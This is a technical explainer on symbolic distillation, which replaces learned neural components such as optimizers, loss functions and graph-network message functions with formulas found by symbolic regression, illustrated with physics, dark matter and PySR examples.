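# Distilling learned neural components into symbolic formulas

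## What it means to replace a learned component with a formula

Symbolic distillation turns a trained neural network, or one part of one, into a short equation or program that does the same job. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the outputs, and have a computer search for a formula that reproduces them. Networks distilled so far include some that predict how particles move and some that help train other networks. A formula usually takes less computation to run than a network, and a person may be able to read it.

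### Networks, loss functions and optimizers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The last layer outputs other numbers, such as a score for "house" and a score for "person". LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, compare the weights to knobs, and a typical network of that time already had hundreds of millions of weights.

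Training is the business of setting the knobs. It needs a loss function, or objective: a formula that takes the network's output and returns one number for how bad that output is. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights. In the plainest optimizer, gradient descent, every weight moves a small distance against its gradient:

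θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇f(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights, f for the loss, ∇f for its gradient and α for the step size. Adam, long the usual choice for deep networks, is more elaborate. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second.

People wrote those rules. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, put a network in their place:

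θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g(∇f(θₜ), φ)

The update g now comes from a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and φ stands for that network's weights. Meta-training is the procedure for setting φ, and each round of it contains a run of ordinary training. Andrychowicz and colleagues let the learned optimizer train a small network for a number of steps, added up the losses along the way, and adjusted φ to lower the total. They repeated this many times, each time on a new problem.

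The learned optimizer beat Adam and other hand-designed rules at training a small digit-recognition network, and it kept its lead when the researchers doubled the number of hidden units. It stopped working well when they changed each unit's activation function from a sigmoid to a ReLU (zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones). A user could not have predicted this by reading the optimizer's weights. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) make this unpredictability one of their two complaints about learned optimizers in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*. The other is that the optimizer network needs memory for its own weights and internal state, in addition to the memory used by the network it trains.

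Researchers can learn a loss function in the same way, and they have done so for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A few terms from that field are needed. As OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines them, the return is the total reward the agent collects, and the policy π is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's usual behavior in that state:

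A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action. If a driving agent can expect a return of 10 from some state, and 12 if it brakes there, braking has an advantage of 2. The probability ratio is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. If an update raises the probability of braking from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5.

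PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, raises the probability of actions with positive advantage but removes the incentive to raise it further once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow band around 1. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) replaced the part of the objective that restrains the policy with a network that takes the ratio and the advantage as inputs. To meta-train the network, they trained whole agents under slightly different versions of it, then shifted its weights toward the versions whose finished agents earned higher returns. They then studied the network and wrote a closed-form formula to replace it.

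### Formulas as trees

Fitting a straight line to data means choosing two constants, because the form of the equation is fixed beforehand. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well as the constants, so it also chooses which variables appear and which operations combine them.

For that it needs a way to store an equation that it can take apart and rebuild, and the common choice is an expression tree. Adam's running average of the gradient makes a small example. With m for the old average and g for the new gradient, the rule is 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g:

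```
            +
          /   \
         ×     ×
        / \   / \
      0.9  m 0.1  g
```

A formula can be represented as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables and constants at the ends. Swapping one variable for another, or replacing a branch with a different one, gives a new equation to try.

Complexity is a score for the size of an equation. In PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program, the default score is the number of nodes in the equation's tree, so the running average scores 7. Users can change this convention because Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, considers the simplest expression to be whichever one its reader finds easiest to interpret. For example, a function familiar to a particle physicist may look strange to someone who works on fluids.

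Large equations can nearly always fit better than small ones, so a search that minimized only error would keep growing its trees. Most programs instead return a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both error and complexity. Suppose the teacher computes exactly the running average above, and m and g are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Four candidates would score as follows.

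| Candidate | Complexity | Mean squared error | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | 0.02 | yes |
| m + g | 3 | 0.82 | no |
| 0.9 × m | 3 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g | 7 | 0 | yes |

The candidate m + g can be discarded because m is both smaller and more accurate. The other three candidates are all defensible. Someone who wants a rough account of the teacher might choose m, but it would not suit someone who wants to run the formula as an optimizer, because m alone never incorporates a new gradient.

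### The basic procedure

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, a software package for distilling parts of networks, lay out the job in a form that fits nearly every case:

1. Pick a component of the trained network, run the network on sample data, and record the numbers that enter and leave that component.
2. Run symbolic regression on the recorded pairs.
3. Choose one equation from the Pareto front.
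4. Put the equation in the component's place, so that the rest of the system now runs on its output.

The component can be a single layer or the entire network. When Zheng and colleagues distilled learned optimizers, they recorded the latest 20 gradients for a weight as the inputs and the teacher's update as the output. Some researchers stop after choosing an equation because they only want to read it. Those who go on to replace the component can test the equation much harder, and they can also compensate for its errors. Tan and colleagues can do this by continuing to train the surrounding network with the equation in place, so that the other weights adjust.

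### Why not search for the formula directly?

Researchers can also search directly among formulas for a good optimizer or loss function, without a teacher. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) found an optimizer named Lion this way in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Lion blends the current gradient with a running average of past ones and keeps only the sign, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from weight decay (a standard pull of the weights toward zero). It matched or beat Adam-type optimizers on most of the tasks they tried, and Google used it in a production system for search advertising.

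Searching for an optimizer takes a lot of compute. There are no recorded answers to compare a candidate with, so the only way to score it is to train a model with it. Chen and colleagues shrank the test task until one run took at most 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, but a single search still used 100 chips for about three days. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, of which 20,000 to 30,000 remained to be evaluated after duplicates were removed. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, put the figure at 30,000 for one seed, meaning one run from one random starting point. Repeating the search brought the total to about 3,000 chip-days, or about eight years on a single chip. Starting from AdamW, a variant of Adam, made the search easier. When Chen's team instead drew two million programs at random and tested them on a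 task that needed little compute, the best was still clearly worse than AdamW.

Zheng and colleagues describe distillation as decoupling the search for a rule from writing it down as a formula. Meta-training first finds the rule as a network, whose weights can be adjusted smoothly using a gradient or an estimate of one. Symbolic regression then only has to imitate a fixed set of numbers. Scoring a candidate formula requires comparing its outputs with those numbers, without a training run. This saves even more computation in reinforcement learning, where testing a candidate in training also requires simulating an environment. Goldie and colleagues left direct symbolic search out of their experiments for that reason, and distilled their teachers on synthetic inputs that required no further simulation.

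However, some of the compute that distillation saves goes into meta-training the teacher, and Goldie and colleagues note that meta-learning experiments can take thousands of TPU-months. Distillation seems to save the most compute when the teacher already exists. It also rewards a formula for resembling a network that does the task well, including that network's faults, whereas direct search rewards the formula for doing the task well. More recently, researchers have used language models to propose candidate algorithms as code. Because these proposals are better than random mutations, researchers need to test only tens of them, few enough to try each on the real task.

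### From experimental data to trained networks

Scientists fitted formulas to data by hand long before computers did; Cranmer counts Kepler's third law and Planck's radiation law as early cases. In the 1970s and 1980s, programs such as BACON rediscovered simple physical laws from idealized data. Genetic programming, which evolves expression trees through mutation, recombination and selection, became the leading general method after John Koza's 1992 work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits LAGRANGE, a system from 1993, with extending equation discovery from static relations to differential equations for systems that change over time.

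The best-known demonstration is Schmidt and Lipson's *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009). They filmed pendulums and air-track oscillators, extracted positions and velocities with motion-tracking software, and used a program to search for equations linking the measurements. For each system, the program returned about ten candidates of different sizes, and a person picked one. Finding the correct expression for the energy of the double pendulum, whose motion can be chaotic, took 30 to 40 hours of computation.

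Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They proved that the scoring rule, as published for systems with several variables, gives every formula the same score, so it could not have produced the results. A repaired version could have, but it contains a consequence of Hamilton's equations or of Newton's second law, so physics was already built into the rule. The objection weakens the claim that the program found the equations without prior knowledge of physics, but it does not show that the equations are wrong. It applies equally to distillation, where people choose the network's structure, its inputs and the permitted operators.

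Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) also used Eureqa, Schmidt and Lipson's software. In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, they trained a network on simulated bodies that attract one another, then ran Eureqa on signals inside the network instead of on the simulation data, and obtained a force law. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) generalized the method in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* and applied it to dark matter. By 2022, Zheng and colleagues had applied it to learned optimizers, and Lu and colleagues had derived their loss formula by hand.

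An equation fitted to a neural network describes the network, which may or may not model nature accurately. This differs from fitting an equation directly to a physical system, such as a pendulum, where the result is a candidate law of nature.

### Four questions about a distilled formula

Reports of success often fail to distinguish four different achievements. Two of these are fidelity, which is how closely the formula's outputs match the teacher's, and task performance, which is how well the whole system does its job with the formula installed. Fidelity and performance tend to rise together. Goldie and colleagues found that the formula closest to the teacher gave better reinforcement learning results than the one PySR selects by balancing accuracy against size. But the two can also diverge. Tan and colleagues distilled a network that had learned the Lorenz system, a classic set of chaotic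 equations, from a single trajectory. The network predicted best on that trajectory, but the formula had a much lower average error on 200 new ones. They suspect that the network had overfitted, a fault that a perfect copy would have reproduced.

Whether the formula is the mechanism is a separate question, and "mechanism" can mean two things. It can mean the law of the system under study. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which networks trained on planetary motion predicted orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave a different force law for different samples, and never Newton's. The formulas gave information about the networks, even though they were wrong about gravity. Mechanism can also mean the computation inside the network, which no record of inputs and outputs can identify, because different computations can give the same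 outputs. For example, m + 0.1 × (g − m) equals the running average above for every possible input, but it takes the difference first and then scales it.

Replacing a learned component with a correct formula may not improve anyone's understanding of it. Schmidt and Lipson had correct equations but said they still faced the challenge of "justifying and giving words to their meaning". The same problem arose with Lion, an optimizer found by search. After redundant statements were removed, its program was about a dozen readable lines, which began by clipping each gradient and taking its arcsine. It took further work to establish that the optimizer didn't need either step.

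## Isolating a component that a formula can describe

The choice of component largely determines whether the search finds a readable formula. A suitable component has few inputs and computes one whole function by itself. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such components, so researchers usually design the network to contain the kind they want.

The number of inputs matters because the search space grows quickly with each one added. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) note in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* that M possible symbols give M^L strings of length L. The constants, which can take any value, enlarge the space further. Ten symbols give 10 billion strings of length 10, and adding five input variables raises this to about 577 billion. Search programs try only a small fraction of these strings, but the right formula is still harder to find in a larger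 space.

Cranmer and colleagues (2020) tried searching for a formula without first isolating a component. They gave Eureqa the raw data from a simulation of six bodies attracting one another and asked for an equation for the second body's acceleration. The equation it returned fitted poorly. It used coordinates of the first, fourth and sixth bodies but not the position of the second, so it could not have been a law of attraction.

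A network can also spread one function over several of its parts. Training lowers the error of the final output, and that error doesn't depend on which part computes the function. Tan and colleagues warn that a single relationship may be split across the network, in which case a formula fitted to one part may not correspond to any physical quantity. To prevent this, researchers use inductive biases, which are built-in restrictions or preferences that steer a network toward some functions over others.

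### A network that passes messages

The standard example is the graph network that Cranmer and colleagues trained on simulated particles. It represents each particle as a node and each interacting pair as an edge between two nodes. The network predicts the acceleration of particle i in three steps:

1. An edge function takes the properties of particle i and of one other particle j, such as position, mass and charge, and returns a list of numbers called a message.
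2. The network adds up the messages to i from all the other particles.
3. A node function takes this sum, together with the properties of i, and returns the acceleration.

With v for a particle's properties and a for its acceleration, this is

aᵢ = φᵥ(vᵢ, Σⱼ φₑ(vᵢ, vⱼ))

The researchers train the edge function φₑ and the node function φᵥ, both ordinary neural networks, together, using only the true accelerations as targets. The structure matches Newtonian mechanics, in which each pair of bodies exert forces on each other, the forces on a body add up, and dividing the sum by the body's mass gives its acceleration. If the network splits the calculation the same way, the edge function is a force law. Its inputs are the properties of two particles, however many the simulation contains.

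This arrangement also lets researchers search for the two functions separately. Suppose each has N candidate formulas. With only the particles' properties and accelerations, researchers would have to test each candidate force law paired with a candidate node function, which makes N² combinations. The trained network also provides the values passed between the two functions, so researchers can compare N candidates with the recorded messages and another N with the node function's recorded outputs, for a total of 2N. In Cranmer and colleagues' example, N is 10⁹. At a million candidates per second, testing 2N would take about 33 minutes and testing N² about 32,000 years.

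The saving is only useful if the messages follow a simple formula. If the network has split the force law in some other way, the separate searches still take little computation, but there is no simple formula to find.

### Why the messages resemble forces

The researchers never gave the network any forces, so it is not obvious that the messages should have anything to do with them. In 2019, Cranmer and colleagues offered a short argument. Assume that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass. If a particle has one neighbor, the node function has to turn that neighbor's message, e₁, into the force it exerts, f₁:

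φᵥ(e₁) = f₁

If it has two neighbors, the node function receives the sum of two messages and has to return the sum of two forces:

φᵥ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φᵥ(e₁) + φᵥ(e₂)

A continuous function with this property is linear, so it can only rotate, stretch or otherwise mix the components of a message in fixed proportions. When messages have as many components as forces (two in a plane, three in space) and the node function is invertible, its inverse gives each message as a linear transformation of the true force.

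The argument does not say which linear transformation, because the node function can undo whatever mixing the edge function does. For a force proportional to 1/r, the 2019 search returned this formula for the first message component:

(0.46 m₂Δy − 1.55 m₂Δx) / r²

Here m₂ is the mass of the other body, r is its distance, and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations. The true force has components proportional to m₂Δx/r² and m₂Δy/r², and the message combines them. The constants 0.46 and −1.55 are arbitrary, so a reader has to recognize the force law from the form of the expression.

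The edge function can also compute either a force, which the node function then divides by mass, or an acceleration, which the node function only has to pass on. Both arrangements give the same predictions. The 1/r and 1/r² laws that Tan and colleagues recovered don't include the receiving body's mass, which suggests that those formulas describe accelerations.

### Keeping the messages short

The argument fails when messages have more components than the forces do. A longer message can carry the sender's position and mass, so the node function can compute the forces itself. Cranmer and colleagues called this a way to "cheat", and tested for it by adding bodies to a three-dimensional simulation after training. Error rose steeply in networks whose messages had more than three components, while networks with two or three performed better.

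There are several ways to shorten a message:

- A bottleneck fixes the number of components in advance, at two or three.
- An L1 penalty adds a small multiple of the components' absolute values to the loss. Components shrink toward zero unless they reduce the prediction error by more than they add in penalty.
- A KL penalty treats each component as a noisy sample and penalizes departures from a standard bell curve, so that unused components contain only noise.
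- Pruning, which Tan and colleagues added in 2026, starts with 100 components and gradually switches off those that vary least. It finishes 65% of the way through training.

The 2020 experiments compared four force laws (electric charges, 1/r, 1/r² and springs) in two and three dimensions. Tan and colleagues tested the same four laws in two dimensions and ran a separate search for each of the two main message components.

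| Training method | Cranmer and colleagues: simulations with the law recovered, of 8 | Tan and colleagues: components with the correct form, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction, 100 components | 0 | 4 |
| Bottleneck | 8 | 8 |
| L1 penalty | 6 | 6 |
| KL penalty | 4 | 4 |
| Pruning | not tested | 8 |

The 2026 count is fairly generous, since it includes formulas with a small extra constant and some that contain only one of the two directions.

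Accurate predictions don't show that a network's parts are readable. The unrestricted networks predicted accelerations about as well as the others. For springs in two dimensions, the test error was 0.047 without restrictions, 0.046 with a bottleneck and 0.045 with an L1 penalty. But the true force accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the unrestricted network's messages, and nearly all of it in the other two.

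The L1 penalty failed for charges in both two and three dimensions. Cranmer and colleagues make no general claim about when recovery will work, but they did recover the charge law with another version of the network. Its edge function returned an energy, which is a single number with no directions to mix. The search found 0.0019 q₁q₂/r, where q₁ and q₂ are the charges, plus terms that don't affect the motion.

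A search can also fail by chance. For three-dimensional springs with a KL penalty, Eureqa returned 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which omits the spring's natural length. PySR, which the researchers used for the controlled comparison, recovered the law in the same setting.

In all these experiments, the researchers were looking for laws they had put into the simulator. They also assumed that forces act between pairs and add up. When they used a bottleneck, they supplied the number of dimensions too. Tan and colleagues say that pruning removes the need to know this number, although in their runs pruning stopped at the dimension of the simulated system. Both teams replaced raw positions with Δx, Δy and r before searching, and the 2026 team also added to r the small constant that the simulator uses to avoid dividing by zero. The search still had to find the power of r and the roles of mass and charge.

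### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known formula. In simulations of the universe, dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. The task was to predict a halo's overdensity δ, the fraction by which the density of matter there exceeds the average. The data contained 215,854 halos, and the network connected those within about 150 million light-years of each other.

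The researchers used an L1 penalty and did not choose the message length in advance. After training, one component varied noticeably, while the other 99 had standard deviations about a million times smaller. The search then produced this formula, in which M is a halo's mass, r is the distance between two halos and C₁ to C₇ are constants:

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

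After the researchers refitted its constants to the original data, the new formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula based on the total mass of neighboring halos within a fixed radius. Some of the improvement may come from flexibility, since the new formula has seven constants and the older one has three. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbor's contribution stays almost constant up to a certain distance and then drops to nearly nothing. In effect, the new formula also adds up mass within a radius, but with a radius fitted to the data.

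To see how well the formula generalized, the researchers removed the 20% of halos with δ above 1 and repeated the procedure on the rest. They obtained the same form of equation. The average errors were:

| | Training halos | Held-out dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Distilled formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network it was distilled from on halos like those in training, but considerably more accurate on halos unlike them. This result comes from one split of one simulation. The researchers give no held-out error for the hand-designed formula, so it is unclear whether the advantage comes from distillation or whether any simple formula of this kind would have done as well.

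### Gravity from planetary orbits

Lemos and colleagues moved from simulated particles to the solar system. They used 30 years of positions and velocities for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from a NASA database and kept another three years for validation. They did not give the network the masses.

They built two of Newton's laws into the network. To impose the third law, the network computes one interaction for each pair of bodies and gives the second body the negative of the first body's value. To impose the second, it divides the sum of the interactions on each body by an adjustable number that acts as the body's mass, instead of using a learned node function. Because no later part of the network can undo a mixture of the force's components, the edge function has to output the force itself. They also rotated the data at random during training, so that the network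 would not depend on the orientation of the solar system, and used spherical coordinates and logarithms to handle the huge range of distances.

PySR tested more than 100 million equations, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The one with the best balance of accuracy and size was Newton's law of gravitation:

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r is its length. The researchers put this formula in place of the edge function and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average mass error from about 9.1% to 1.6%. The network's predicted orbits had drifted away from the real ones after several months. With the new masses, the formula predicted the three validation years as well as Newton's law with the correct masses. The least accurate masses belonged to bodies that hardly pull on anything else in the data. A body's own mass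 cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the motion of its neighbors.

Lemos and colleagues say that the recovery was possible only because of these inductive biases. The search had to find how the force depends on distance and on the two masses. That is a substantial part of the law of gravitation, but far from all of Newtonian mechanics.

### Chaotic motion and known equations

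Sometimes the data come in unhelpful coordinates. The Lorenz system has three variables, and Tan and colleagues used a random linear map to turn them into ten observed quantities. Their network had a linear encoder that reduced the ten quantities to three, a small nonlinear network that predicted how those three would change, and a linear decoder that converted the result back. The encoder and decoder are too simple to represent chaotic dynamics, so the middle network has to, and they distilled that network.

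They trained on the first half of one long trajectory. On the second half, the mean squared error was 8.2 for the original network and 15.7 for the version with the formula. Fine-tuning the encoder around the formula reduced the latter to 12.7. All three errors were small compared with the variance of the data, about 8,600. But both versions with the formula beat the network on the 200 new trajectories, so anyone choosing by a conventional test on held-out data from the same trajectory would have chosen the wrong model.

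The distilled equations cannot be turned into the Lorenz equations by a linear change of coordinates. Two of the three distilled equations contain products of three variables, though with small coefficients. The Lorenz equations multiply at most two variables together, and a linear change of coordinates cannot alter that. The distilled equations do reproduce the Lorenz system's two-lobed shape. The design supplied the correct number of hidden variables and an encoder of the same type as the map that had scrambled the data. It also limited the search to addition, subtraction and multiplication, the only operations the Lorenz equations need.

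The same team distilled physics-informed networks, whose training loss includes a penalty for violating a known differential equation. The component was the entire network, which took only position and time, or time alone, as inputs. Each network trained on ten data points. The researchers then sampled it at 5,000 points, which gave the search more data.

| System | True solution | Distilled formula | Built into the training |
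|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) | Equation, starting and boundary conditions |
| Traveling wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) | Equation, starting and boundary conditions |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) | Equation and both its constants |

The match is close, apart from the oscillator's frequency and its small phase shift. But the researchers already knew the governing equations, except for one constant in each of the heat and wave equations, which the network had to estimate. These experiments show that distillation can turn a numerical solution into a formula, which is much easier than discovering the governing equations.

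### Outcomes as solutions to an optimization problem

A bottleneck can also express an assumption unrelated to forces. In *OptScientist*, Ma, Liang and Zhu (2026) assume that the data result from maximizing something, as when a person picks the more attractive of two gambles. Their network gives every possible outcome a score that depends on the circumstances, and outcomes with higher scores are more likely. The last layer is a single block with separate parts for the objective and for any constraints. After training, the researchers freeze the network and run symbolic regression on each active part.

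The system was tested on 99 problems made from physics formulas. Each problem treated one variable as a decision, with noisy choices generated to favor values that made the formula larger. The system recovered the objective in 88 problems when the decision had five options and in 78 when it could take any value in a range. Adding noise to the training inputs raised the five-option count to 92, so differences of a few problems probably mean little.

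A distilled formula counts as "recovered" here if it ranks the possible outcomes in the same order as the true objective, even if its form differs. In one problem, the true objective is 1/r², but 1/r would also pass because it ranks all positive distances in the same order. Ma and colleagues separately compare the predicted choice probabilities, which are sensitive to such differences, with the true ones and report that they are close.

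The benchmark satisfies the optimization assumption by design, and the researchers expect the method to fail when the real process is very different. They also applied it to two real datasets, where only its predictions can be checked. A formula with five constants predicted 82.9% of people's choices between gambles, close to the best of the much larger models. A formula with 11 parameters predicted 78.6% of quarterly US interest-rate decisions. The accuracies for the interest-rate formulas are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests the test set covered only about 14 quarters.

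### Signs that a component is unsuitable

Some warning signs appear before the search, and others only in its results:

- The component has dozens of inputs and no natural way to combine them into a few. Tan and colleagues had to compress the inputs of language-model layers before searching, which discards information.
- After a penalty or pruning, there is no clear gap between the outputs that vary and those that don't.
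- Error climbs when the number of particles changes. The component may be sharing its function with another part of the network.
- Accuracy improves only gradually as formulas get larger. For the 1/r law in two dimensions, the error fell from 2.48 to 0.47 when the formula reached the correct form, and six more units of complexity lowered it only to 0.38.
- Different samples of inputs give different kinds of formula, as with the transformers trained on planetary orbits. Formulas that differ only by a linear mixture are not a concern.

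The usual remedy is to retrain the network with a stronger inductive bias. If that isn't possible, SLIME can fit a formula that holds only near one chosen input. Tan and colleagues recommend it for components too complex to describe as a whole. Identifying which inputs matter most is less ambitious but may be enough in many cases, according to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025).

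## Searching for the formula and choosing among candidates

After isolating a component and before searching for a formula, a researcher has to decide which inputs to sample, how to scale them, which operators to allow and how large a formula to accept. A poor decision about any of these can prevent the search from finding the right formula.

### Inputs and scaling

The inputs can come from real runs of the system or from an artificial distribution. Real runs cover the conditions in which the component normally works, but their variables often move together. Suppose the teacher computes the running average 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g, where m is the previous average and g is the current gradient. If the gradient changes slowly during the recorded run, g stays close to m, and the formulas m, g and 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g all fit about equally well. Sampling m and g independently makes it possible to tell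 the formulas apart. But artificial inputs may include combinations that never occur in practice. The network wasn't trained on those, so the search may be fitting formulas to arbitrary outputs.

Whether a search finds the right formula also depends on the range of the inputs. As Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) note in *ERBench*, x² and x² + log x are almost impossible to tell apart when x is large and the data are slightly noisy, although the log term may be scientifically important. When they sampled eˣ − x³ over a series of shifted intervals, the success rates of two search programs varied with the interval.

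A trained network can label as many inputs as the researcher wants, but a search may not need many. In a test on 40 physics formulas, PySR recovered 96.5% on average from five sample points per input variable, and all of them from 80. For large datasets, PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* suggests a random sample of about 1,000 points, unless the data are very noisy or have many variables.

Scaling is harder to get right. In raw units, outputs can span many orders of magnitude, and then the squared error depends almost entirely on the largest ones. The usual remedy is standardization, which subtracts each variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Neural networks train well on standardized inputs, but formulas can get longer. The product x₁x₂ has a complexity of 3. With means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and standardized variables z₁ and z₂, the same product is

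(μ₁ + σ₁z₁)(μ₂ + σ₂z₂)

which has a complexity of 11. Dividing each variable by a typical value, without subtracting anything, avoids this. Products and powers then keep their form apart from a constant factor.

### Operators and size

By default, PySR allows only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each extra operator enlarges the search, so its tuning guide recommends using as few as possible and avoiding redundant ones. For example, cosine is unnecessary if sine is available, because the search can add a phase shift. The guide also recommends forbidding sines inside sines, which otherwise turn up often.

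If a needed operator is missing, the search can only approximate the true formula. An operator that doesn't belong can also fit well by accident. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, tested 25 symbolic regression methods on datasets that included Kepler's original figures for six planets. Kepler's third law makes a planet's period proportional to a^1.5, where a is the size of its orbit. Among the best formulas the methods found, the one closest to the law in accuracy and size was

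1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

in standardized units. Its R², the share of the variation that a formula explains, rounds to 1.00. But tanh levels off, so the formula implies that all sufficiently distant planets take about the same time to orbit the Sun.

Users can also assign an operator a higher complexity without banning it. In Tan and colleagues' software, sine and exponential each add 3 to a formula's complexity by default, while addition counts for 1. They stay in the formula only if they reduce the error enough to offset the added complexity.

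The last setting is the maximum complexity, which is 30 by default in PySR. The tuning guide recommends a limit slightly above the size the user hopes for, such as 35 for a formula of complexity 30, so that the search can pass through larger intermediate forms. A limit that is too low can make the search miss a formula, because the error may hardly fall until most of the pieces are in place. When Tan and colleagues distilled one message component from their 1/r² simulation, the error fell only from 0.0888 to 0.0843 between complexity 1 and complexity 10, then dropped to 0.0128 at complexity 18, where the full force law appeared. With a limit of 10, they would have concluded that the component had no simple formula. Setting the limit too high slows the search and allows terms that fit noise.

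### How PySR searches

No known method finds the best formula quickly in every case. Virgolin and Pissis proved in 2022 that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so a method that solved every instance quickly would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For example, suppose there is one data point with inputs 6, 10 and 15 and a target of 53, and addition is the only operator. An exact formula is then a sum of those inputs, with repeats allowed, that equals 53. Finding one is easy with three small numbers (15 + 10 + 10 + 6 + 6 + 6 works), but the general problem, which includes long lists of large numbers, is a version of the subset sum problem, which is itself NP-hard. The proof concerns the worst case, so a search without guarantees may still do well on many practical problems.

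PySR uses an evolutionary search. Cranmer describes the algorithm, and the numbers below are the current defaults in PySR's *API Reference*.

1. PySR creates 31 separate populations, each containing 27 expressions. They start out small and random.
2. It draws 15 expressions at random from one population and holds a tournament. The fittest wins with a probability of 0.982. If it doesn't win, PySR sets it aside and gives the next fittest the same chance. Fitness depends on error, with a penalty for any complexity that has recently been common in the population. This keeps both small and large formulas in the running.
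3. It copies the winner and mutates the copy. A mutation may replace an operator, add or delete a node, change a constant slightly or, very rarely, substitute an entirely new tree.
4. About 2.6% of the time, it uses crossover instead, which means that two tournament winners exchange branches.
5. The new expression replaces the oldest member of the population, even if another member is less accurate. This stops a population from settling too early on one kind of formula.
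6. After many rounds, PySR simplifies the expressions algebraically and fits the constants in some of them with BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimizer.
7. Some expressions migrate. They come from the other populations or from a permanent record of the most accurate formula found at each complexity.

PySR repeats steps 2 to 7, and the permanent record supplies the Pareto front at the end.

Fitting the constants can change which candidate is selected. For the running average, the candidate 0.8 × m + 0.5 × g has the correct form, but its mean squared error is 0.17 if m and g are independent with variance 1. The cruder candidate m has an error of 0.02, so it would usually win a tournament against the first. After BFGS changes the first candidate's constants to 0.9 and 0.1, its error is zero.

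PySR doesn't simplify after every mutation because some useful formulas are reachable only through redundant ones. Cranmer's example is x × x − x × x. If PySR doesn't simplify this to zero, the next mutation can turn it into x × x − x × y.

The search has no natural end. According to the tuning guide, new families of expressions may turn up after the search appears to have settled, and PySR's author often leaves final runs going for a week. Tan and colleagues' searches on physics networks each took about 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop processor.

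### Choosing one formula from the front

PySR gives each formula on the front a score. For formula j, which follows formula j − 1 in order of complexity, the score is

−log(lossⱼ / lossⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁)

The score measures how much the logarithm of the error falls for each unit of added complexity. It is high where the front has a sharp drop. Three formulas with complexities of 3, 5 and 7 might score as follows:

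| Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | none, because there is no simpler formula to compare |
| 5 | 0.05 | −log(0.05 / 0.50) / 2 ≈ 1.15 |
| 7 | 0.048 | −log(0.048 / 0.05) / 2 ≈ 0.02 |

The formula with complexity 5 has by far the highest score. According to PySR's current documentation, the default setting, "best", picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest on the front. Here the cutoff is 1.5 × 0.048 = 0.072, so the formula with complexity 5 qualifies and PySR picks it.

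The cutoff matters when the error drops sharply more than once. If there were a fourth formula with a complexity of 9 and a loss of 0.01, its score would be about 0.78, still below 1.15, but the cutoff would fall to 0.015 and only the new formula would qualify. The "best" setting would then choose complexity 9. The "score" setting ignores the cutoff and would still choose complexity 5.

Candidates on a real Pareto front can have nearly equal scores. In Tan and colleagues' 1/r² example, the formula with complexity 16 gives the horizontal and vertical separations equal weight, and the one with complexity 18 gives the vertical separation a weight of 0.59. Their scores work out to about 0.34 and 0.35, respectively. The larger formula has half the error of the smaller one, which the cutoff would have excluded regardless of its score.

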